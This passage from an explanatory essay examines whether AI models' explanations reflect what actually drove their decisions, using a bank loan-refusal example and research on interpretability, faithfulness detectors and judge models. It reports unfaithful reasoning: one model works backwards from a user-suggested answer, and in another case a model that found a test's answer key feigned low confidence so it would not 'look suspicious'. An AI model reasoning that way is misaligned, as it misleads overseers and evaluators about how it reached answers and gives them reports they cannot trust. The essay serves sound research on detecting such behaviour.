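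The bank runs the model on the file with the harmless note and saves the activations. Then it runs the model on the original file, but at one chosen layer it replaces the activations at the note's tokens with the saved ones. The later layers compute their results from the replaced activations, and the bank counts refusals over many runs. If the refusal rate falls from 0.80 to 0.45, the patch has removed 0.35 of the note's total effect of 0.50, or 70%.

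Repeating this at every layer shows where the influence travels. A patch at the bottom of the network has the same effect as replacing the note, so it should bring the rate down to 0.30. Near the top, the same patch should barely change the rate, because attention heads have already moved the relevant information from the note to later tokens. The bank can then patch those later tokens to see where the information went.

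Researchers often record the margin, the difference between the logits of two competing answers, because it is sensitive to small changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used it on two-step questions, such as one whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons (units that each output a single number) and copied their activations from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the full question. The small model Qwen3-1.7B then answered "Simba". Across three small models, copying activations this way reversed which of the two answers had the higher logit in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons reversed none.

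Part of this effect came from general disruption rather than from replacing "Scar" with "Simba". When Yavuz set the same neurons to values taken from an unrelated question, the margin also shrank, typically by 85–92%, though the figure varied widely.

Setting activations to zero can be more misleading. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B about capital cities and zeroed 12 neurons chosen for their effect. This cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied between questions. The answer depended on these neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about Paris in particular. Likewise, if the bank zeroed some neurons and saw fewer refusals, it might have damaged something the model needs for every loan file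 and learned nothing about the note.

### Building an attribution graph

With patching, the tester has to choose where to look. An attribution graph starts from the output and traces the influences on it back to the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a map made of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a more readable substitute for the parts of the model that contain the neurons. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features. They train it to reproduce the original outputs with few features active at once, and only about a hundred are active at each token. A person can look at the passages that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".

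On a varied set of text passages, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model picked the same most likely next token as the original only half the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and hold them fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add the difference as an error term. The corrected version's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but it may still reach that output in a different way.

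The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of the edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the weight of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose that in a graph of the loan refusal, a "negative recommendation" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "refuse". It contributes 2. If a "short time in job" feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes 1, a quarter of the input has no explanation. The trail stops at an error term, because nothing in the graph leads into it. In one representative graph for the test model, 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms.

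Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers then group related features by hand.

The result describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until researchers test it by intervening on the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The original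 model therefore did use the route through Texas, though not only that route.

Short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features in the test model, the effects on other features correlated well (0.72) with the influences shown in the graph. But differences between the substitute model and the original grew considerably from layer to layer.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computed them. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features at the letter B but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. A graph of the loan refusal might show that the word "declining" in the note promoted the refusal, but not why the model attended to the note. The graph also normally includes only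 active features. If the note worked by suppressing a feature for steady income, that feature would be missing unless the analyst suspected this and added it.

Not everyone accepts that a substitute is necessary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that about 90% of those in one open model have one main function. An explanation based on neurons would at least refer to parts of the model itself. But in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, features did substantially better than neurons on every measure, though the researchers counted only strongly active neurons.

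### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph contained two parallel routes. In the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two routes combined to give 95.

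The researchers asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how people learn to add at school. Adding 6 and 9 roughly matches the last-digit route, but neither route involved carrying. A graph of the answer 95 in this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so asking for an explanation had not changed the method.

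Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, a model can be good at a task without having access to how it does the task. Checking the stated method would not reveal the mismatch, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. But the model gave this explanation after its answer, on a problem that needs no written steps, so the case provides little evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it decides.

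### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The other case concerns reasoning written before the answer. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Claude 3.5 Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4.

According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the suggested answer. Features for the 4 in the prompt and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 ÷ 5, and then to 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently led to those instead. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 correctly whatever answer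 they suggested.

In the cosine problem, the model based its calculation on the suggested answer, though a reader would think the calculation produced the answer. The colleague's note similarly influenced the loan model's decision through its reasoning, which didn't mention the note. Changing the suggested answer is enough to show that the model depends on it, but the graph also shows that the suggestion works by determining an intermediate step that looks like independent evidence.

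A medical example is closer to the loan decision. The model had to choose a further symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and other symptoms. It suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the facts of the case activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure. Suppressing the preeclampsia features made the model suggest loss of appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. The bank needs a similar ranking of how much each item in a loan file contributed.

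Tracing might not explain a given decision. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly the successes. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's computation. The prompts were short, and in the cosine problem the researchers suspected in advance what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the suggested answer, because that depends on attention patterns. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from October 2024. The two cases prove that a model's stated reasons can differ from its computation in these ways, but they don't measure how often this happens.

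### Several accounts of one network

A successful intervention supports a causal account, but another account might pass the same test. Researchers use causal abstraction to define precisely when an account matches the network. A simple model of the loan decision might use a rule to combine two yes-or-no variables: whether the applicant's time in the job is short, and whether a colleague advised against the loan. This simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network's activations, and intervening on a variable leads to the same decision as the matching intervention on the network.

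To test this, a researcher takes a variable's value from a run on another file and inserts it into the simple model, then patches the matching activations into the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the simple model and the network give the same output.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many accounts could get a perfect score on the same network. They trained tiny networks, small enough to check exhaustively. One learned the function XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

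The team tried two candidate algorithms on the network, which has six hidden neurons. Both fitted it perfectly, with 159 ways in all of matching them to its neurons. The team also worked in the other direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the whole task alone. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

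Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 when the team increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't leave a single one either, since many were equally simple.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not be a problem if an account only has to predict and control what the network does. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This argument holds for some questions about the loan. If two accounts place the note's influence in different neurons but give the same estimate of how much it raised the chance of refusal, the bank could send the applicant the same letter based on either one. The difference between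 the accounts would matter if the bank wanted to remove the note's influence by altering the network, or if the accounts gave different predictions for untested files.

Language models are vastly larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so the counts don't carry over. Yavuz's patches show that the problem does exist in language models. Patching all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the 12 included at least two groups, with no neuron in common, that each reversed it when patched alone. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4 logits, and in 4 of the other 13 cases. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results. If the loan model were choosing directly between two words, a refusal probability of 0.80 would be a margin of ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.4 logits, so redundant pathways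 might also give its refusal several sufficient causes inside the network.

The circuits researchers find in a language model can also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits found by one common method change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found more stability among large components, but these were mostly the same for unrelated tasks, so identifying them reveals little about any particular task.

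### A map that fits any account

Finding a causal abstraction requires a map from the network's activations to the variables of the simple model. Researchers usually consider only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, although the definition does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of those activations.

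Roughly, an unrestricted map can recover the entire input from the activations, compute the hypothesised algorithm's answer after the intervention, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses the order of the names to choose one. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched even an untrained language model with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had failed to learn the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only after the language model was trained.

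But the flexible map had low accuracy when it was tested on sentences that shared no names with those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be crucial in judging such accounts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem as a result about what it means, in a minimal sense, for a network to implement an algorithm. But it argues that a good explanation also has to predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and that a contrived map will rarely help with that.

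This reply is convincing, and it suggests that an analyst who claims to have found the "colleague's advice" variable in the loan model should use it to predict decisions on files with differently worded notes from other colleagues. Using only linear maps is a weaker safeguard, because *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even these can combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

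Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem. The substitute learns its features from general text before anyone proposes an explanation for a particular prompt, so nobody can fit it to a preferred explanation of one loan decision. But the analyst still labels and groups the features, and could do so in a way that suits that explanation.

### Turning activations into words

Even a pruned graph takes an expert hours to read, so researchers have looked for ways to translate activations into words directly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. For layer ℓ it computes

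*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>,

where *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the activations at that layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> for those at the last layer, at the same token and later ones. The average runs over many passages of text. Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the model's own final step, which turns activations into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to write "France" at some point. These directions together form the J-space.

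The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" was active in the J-space although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model answered with the yuan. A concept in the J-space can affect an answer without appearing in the text, as the colleague's note may have done.

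The J-space covers only part of the computation, though. In Claude, it contained 6–7% of the variance of the activations representing a typical concept. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that a J-lens reading is mathematically an expectation about the model's upcoming output, mostly over a short range. If "colleague" appeared in the reading for the loan file, it would show that the model was inclined to write the word, but not that the colleague's advice led to the refusal.

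Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the J-space to detect unfaithful reasoning. Their system, VERITAS, starts with questions for which they have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought. It divides each chain into five phases and averages the activations in each phase, layer by layer. It then subtracts the average for the unfaithful chains from the average for the faithful ones:

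Δ<sub>ℓ,p</sub> = mean of (*h*<sup>faithful</sup><sub>ℓ,p</sub> − *h*<sup>unfaithful</sup><sub>ℓ,p</sub>),

where ℓ is the layer and *p* the phase. The result is a direction that points from unfaithful to faithful reasoning at that stage. VERITAS looks for the words whose J-space directions are closest to it and calls them anchors.

For a new chain, the system measures how closely the activations align with the anchors at every layer and phase. It describes the resulting trajectory by where the alignment is strong, which anchors are involved, and how steadily the alignment changes from one phase or layer to the next. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

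Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on five datasets. BonaFide contains 1,016 chains that followed a misleading hint, and a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The other four datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, where experts labeled chains about algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Because 87.5% of the BonaFide chains are unfaithful, a detector could get high accuracy there by always answering "unfaithful". The main score is therefore balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The table shows averages over the five datasets for activations from two small models.

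| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Early answering | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| Answer tracing, based on logits | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS did best on BonaFide (0.85 and 0.88) and worst on the biomedical questions (0.64 and 0.62). When Wang and colleagues trained it on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested it on another without changing it, it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy.

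The comparison makes VERITAS look somewhat better than it should. The judges were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they answered without any reasoning of their own. A current frontier model would probably do much better. Wang and colleagues also report the highest-scoring combination of features for VERITAS, but they chose the probe's layer in advance.

A more serious limitation is that most of the chains came from other models. Wang and colleagues ran the finished texts through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activations of these two models, which can't show what happened inside the model that made the decision. VERITAS may have learned to recognize properties of the text, and the BonaFide label itself depends on one such property, whether the chain admits to using the hint. VERITAS could still be a useful detector, but the bank would learn little about its own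 model's refusal from the activations of a second model processing the explanation.

The anchors also do not explain the decision. Those that best distinguished faithful chains from unfaithful ones on BonaFide included "text", "provided", "clearly" and "assess". An applicant could not tell from these words whether the colleague's note had affected the decision.

### Whether the words describe the computation

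Activation verbalisers describe a model's activations in full sentences. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers train one language model to take in another's activations and reward it for correct statements about them, such as what text the other model was processing or what instructions were hidden in its prompt. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had come across the answer key to a test. According to the verbaliser's output, the model would give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious", and the model did answer that way.

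That agreement is encouraging, but a perceptive reader who knew about the answer key might have guessed the same thing. A verbaliser is a language model, and it tends to guess when the activations don't give enough information. If it can recover the loan file from the activations, it can also make up a sensible reason for the refusal, as the loan model can when asked afterwards. Its training rewards statements that developers can check. They usually can't check a statement about why a model decided something, so a verbaliser's success on checkable statements may not extend to its explanations of decisions.

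A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn the activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. This tests the text, because leaving out a lot will make the reconstruction poor. But a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains the information. The activations for the loan file presumably represent the applicant's name, address and savings as well, and a text that described them all would allow a good reconstruction without identifying what mattered to the refusal. The two models could also come to use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand.

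Testing whether a verbaliser's statement is faithful therefore takes another intervention. Suppose the verbaliser writes that the loan model "is deferring to the colleague". The bank can patch in the activations from the file with the harmless note and run both models again. If the statement disappears and the refusal rate drops towards 0.30, the verbaliser has picked up something that affected the decision. If the rate drops but the statement stays, the statement was a guess. The bank should also give the verbaliser's task to an ordinary language model that sees only the loan file. If that model writes the same sentence, the verbaliser may have inferred it from the file too.

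## What a coherence score measures

Every test so far required more runs of the loan model or access to its activations. A coherence score requires only the finished explanation, so scoring every letter the bank sends takes little compute. Suppose a second language model reads the letter that cites eight months in the job and gives it 1.0 for logic and 0.9 for clarity, on scales from 0 to 1. The letter's coherence score is the average, 0.95.

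### Predictable text

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A program runs the model over the text, records the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens before it appeared, and computes

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub> ].

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

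Fluent text tends to have low perplexity, but some incoherent text does too. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity did not match ratings of coherence for texts that models wrote while researchers altered their activations. The likely reason is repetition. After the same token has appeared 20 times, a model gives a high probability to its appearing again, so the text has very low perplexity.

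Perplexity also tends to be lower when a refusal letter gives the usual reasons. Lenders often cite a short time in a job and rarely cite a colleague's opinion, so a letter that mentioned the note's influence would probably have a higher perplexity than the one that left it out.

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well perplexity separates good chains of thought from bad ones. It reports AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good chain above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. On two sets of mathematics problems, where "good" meant that the steps were correct, perplexity scored between 0.68 and 0.77 for three small models. On the logic and misconception questions of *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), whose labels concern faithfulness, it scored between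 0.45 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The two tests also covered different subjects, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop.

### Grading against a rubric

A judge model is a language model that grades text, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the judge model was OpenAI's o3, which gave full marks to reasoning that was coherent and logically supported the answer, whether or not the answer was right. The paper calls this grade "faithfulness".

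The researchers checked the grades by comparing several judge models on 16 outputs. Agreement between judges was 0.75 and 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reasonable evidence that the judges apply the rubric the same way. But two judges could both give the loan letter 0.95 without either having any information about what the note did.

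Lv and colleagues call the two properties causal faithfulness and observable faithfulness. Written reasoning is causally faithful if it reflects the computations that caused the answer, and observably faithful if it is logically valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. Their method aims at observable faithfulness. A rubric applied to the text alone can measure only observable faithfulness, so a bank that buys a tool with a "faithfulness score" should find out which property the score measures.

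Measures of an explanation's readability can be nearly unrelated to measures of its faithfulness to the model. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) studied explanations that describe a network through the concepts it represents. An automatic coherence measure predicted people's readability ratings better than GPT-4 did, but correlations between readability and faithfulness measures were only 0.0 to 0.3.

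Judge models also make mistakes about coherence itself. *C2-Faith* (2026) took verified chains of reasoning and either replaced one step with one that didn't follow or deleted some steps. Judge models were much worse at locating the bad step than at detecting that a chain contained one. They also consistently overestimated how complete the shortened chains were. An explanation that omits a factor therefore has a good chance of getting a high grade, even when the omission leaves a logical gap that a careful reader could see.

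### Counting causal links

Another kind of score treats an account as a chain of causes and effects. Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, used chains to explain why an event in the news was likely, not why a model made a decision. For each neighboring pair of events, GPT-4 answered whether the first could cause the second. Three scores follow from the answers:

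- Causality is the share of links that GPT-4 accepted.
- Informativeness is the number of accepted links in an unbroken run through the event that needs explaining.
- Coherence is the length of the longest unbroken run of accepted links anywhere in the chain.

The paper's example is a chain of seven events, with the one to be explained in the middle. GPT-4 accepts the first two links, rejects the next two and accepts the last two. Causality is 4/6, or 0.67, and coherence is 2. Informativeness is 0 because both rejected links connect to the middle event, so none of the accepted links explains it.

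The loan letter could become this chain: eight months in the job → income hard to predict → missed payments likely → refusal. Suppose the judge rejects the first link, because a new employee can have a steady salary, and accepts the other two. Causality is then 0.67 and coherence is 2. A franker account would name the main cause: a colleague advised against the loan → refusal. If the judge accepts this single link, causality is 1.00 but coherence is only 1. The letter gets the higher coherence score even though it omits the main cause, and inserting another plausible link would raise its score further.

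GPT-4 was asked whether one event *can* cause another. Job tenure and a colleague's advice can both cause a refusal. Finding out which one caused the refusal in this file takes an experiment, such as deleting the note.

Even the general question is hard to answer reliably. When Koupaee and colleagues had GPT-4o list all the causal links in a news story, its balanced accuracy was 71%. This rose to 79% when four copies of the model, each assigned a different kind of evidence, discussed the links first. In one discussion, about the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, three of the four copies concluded that customers' withdrawals caused the collapse. The benchmark labels the collapse as the cause of the withdrawals, so the study counts the fourth copy as correct. But the article states that the bank could no longer cope with the withdrawals, which supports the majority.

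### The same letter without the note

None of these scores can show what caused the refusal, because they depend only on the letter's wording. Without the colleague's note, the model would still refuse in 30% of runs, and in some of them it could write the same letter. The letter would score 0.95 with or without the note. But when the note is in the file, the letter omits a factor that raised the probability of refusal by 0.50.

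A better judge would not help if it received only the letter. A judge that also received the file could detect that the letter doesn't mention the note, which would give the bank something to test. But the judge could not determine whether the note affected the decision, because the file is the same whether or not the model relied on the note.

### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

A full chain of thought is much longer than a letter, so it might contain clues about which considerations were decisive. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring each step's importance and then asking judge models to find the important steps.

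They define importance as a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let *V*(*s*) be the probability that the model reaches the response's original final answer when it continues from the text *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the same probability once step *a* has been added. Then

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

The researchers estimated the two probabilities by having the model finish the response 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one long response to a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake in its work. The first was about whether it had set the problem up wrongly, and the probability didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where it found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look alike, so a reader would have no reason to treat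 only the second as decisive.

With 50 resamples per step, a change in probability may have to be as large as about 0.28 to be detected reliably. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which lets them pool the resamples within each stretch, giving 1,250 for a stretch of 25 steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that the probability jumped there by more than 0.10. When they selected steps using half the resamples and checked them on the other half, 97–99% held up. The method works less well when the probability climbs gradually, because it may attribute the whole change to a single step.

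A step's advantage, *A*, compares it with the average of what the model might have written at that point, including the step itself. If the model writes the step with probability π, the effect of replacing it with a different one is *A*/(1 − π). Suppose the loan model writes "eight months is short" in 90% of runs and then refuses with probability 0.82, but refuses with probability 0.62 when it writes something else. The average is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.80, so the sentence has an advantage of only 0.02, even though replacing it would lower the refusal rate by 0.20.

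A step can therefore have a low advantage because it was unimportant or merely because it was predictable. Du and colleagues accept this, noting that a calculation a capable model always carries out has no advantage even if the answer depends on it. But this ambiguity weakens one of their conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. However, the model still wrote out its reasoning in each of the 50 continuations, and it may have needed that reasoning every time.

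The study also includes a hint test, which used 100 online posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Readers had overwhelmingly answered yes to each. The hint was an added sentence saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The small model Qwen3-1.7B said the writer was not in the wrong in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

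In one cued response, the model discussed the friend's advice, the author's intentions and the harm done before siding with the expert. Because the response mentioned the expert, it would have passed a hint test. But the probability of the expert's answer was close to 1 from the first step, so no later sentence made it noticeably more likely.

### Judges and trained critics

Du and colleagues then tested whether a model could identify the consequential steps by reading the response. They used four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge received the question, the target answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers also trained the same four models as critics, using the measured probabilities from mathematics problems, and tested them on held-out problems and a separate competition set.

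The main score averages the share of flagged steps that are consequential as the judge flags more and more steps, until it has found all the consequential ones. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that flagged steps at random would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would fall short of 1, because the labels are themselves estimates. Comparing estimates from one half of the resamples with labels from the other gives a noise ceiling of about 0.6.

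The best judge scored 0.065 on the held-out problems, about a ninth of the ceiling, and 0.080 on the competition set, about a sixth. The critics did better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges in the table cover critics of different sizes and both test sets.

| Measure | Final answer | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main score | Wrong | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 |
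| Main score | Right | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Success rate for the top 0.5% of steps | Wrong | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Success rate for the top 0.5% of steps | Right | 0.08–0.29 | 0.56–0.72 |

For wrong answers, the critics' few most confident choices were about as accurate as possible given the noise, while the untrained judges' most confident choices were correct at most 19% of the time. For right answers, both did badly and training made much less difference. The critics may have succeeded partly because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to flag such sentences without understanding the rest.

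The responses came from small Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly with thinking mode off, and the judging tests used only mathematics. In the one test with thinking mode on, the critics scored 0.037–0.066 on held-out steps, where the ceiling was about 0.3. The judges were not frontier models either, and their scores rose with size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for the best, so a stronger judge would probably do better. The critics barely improved with size, which suggests that the text itself contains little of the information they need, but testing four related models can't prove that. Even a judge that found every consequential sentence would miss the colleague's note if the chain never mentioned it.

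### How a good explanation affects its readers

A convincing explanation can also change what readers think of the decision. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judge models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with an explanation attached, which was either a plain justification, a chain of thought, or an explanation using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

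| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain | Chain of thought | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so someone who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when it came with empty text in the form of an explanation, and much more likely to reject it when the explanation was borrowed from another question, so the content had to support the answer for an explanation to increase acceptance.

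Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation, though explanations misled Luna on a separate set of images. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem themselves first, gave limited protection that varied by model. The bank should therefore not assume that a judge model can assess a refusal independently after reading the letter that defends the refusal.

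There is less evidence on people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 participants, and each participant judged eight answers.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
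|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The figures for wrong answers don't establish Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought and explanations written afterwards persuade people whether or not the answer is right. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, a difference of less than roughly 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and chains of thought made no difference. The benefit of arguments for and against is also too small to be sure of, though the bank could try them cheaply.

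Another result is more relevant to faithfulness. Participants said that 56.5% of R1's own chains of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83.0% of the explanations written afterwards. Participants rated these later explanations the most helpful, even though they had the weakest connection to R1's process. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them to argue for answers that R1 had already given.

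Comparing responses may make readers more careful. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a model's response whatever kind of explanation came with it, but that false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked several responses side by side. A refused applicant gets only one letter, so they can't make that comparison. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of responses of unequal quality, and even then their trust did not always follow the quality.

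### What coherence is good for

Some faults are visible in the text. If the letter says that eight months meets the bank's requirement and then that the loan was refused because eight months is too short, it can't be a correct account of a decision made under that requirement. If the chain of thought lists only points in the applicant's favor and then recommends refusal, something it doesn't mention may have influenced the result. Stance consistency checks look for such mismatches between reasoning, explanation and answer. The bank could run them on every letter without access to the model.

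A low score is more informative than a high one. Suppose that 95% of faithful letters and 90% of unfaithful ones pass a coherence check. Passing multiplies the odds that a letter is faithful by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90), while failing doubles the odds that it is unfaithful, because 10% of unfaithful letters fail, compared with 5% of faithful ones. These figures are invented, but the imbalance will occur whenever models write coherently regardless of how they decided.

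Even a failed check doesn't prove that an account is unfaithful. The model may have reasoned inconsistently, in which case an inconsistent account describes it correctly and the bank should reconsider the decision. The bank should check the model's original text before anyone edits it, because an editor, or a coherence agent like the one that made SHAP narratives less accurate, can remove a contradiction from the letter without changing how the model decided.

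## Combining the evidence and judging the finished explanation

The bank has a coherence score for its refusal letter, measurements of what changed the decision, and an estimate of how much influence passed through the written reasoning. The person approving the letter may want a single number. How the bank combines these results can determine whether a misleading letter is approved.

### Averaging the scores

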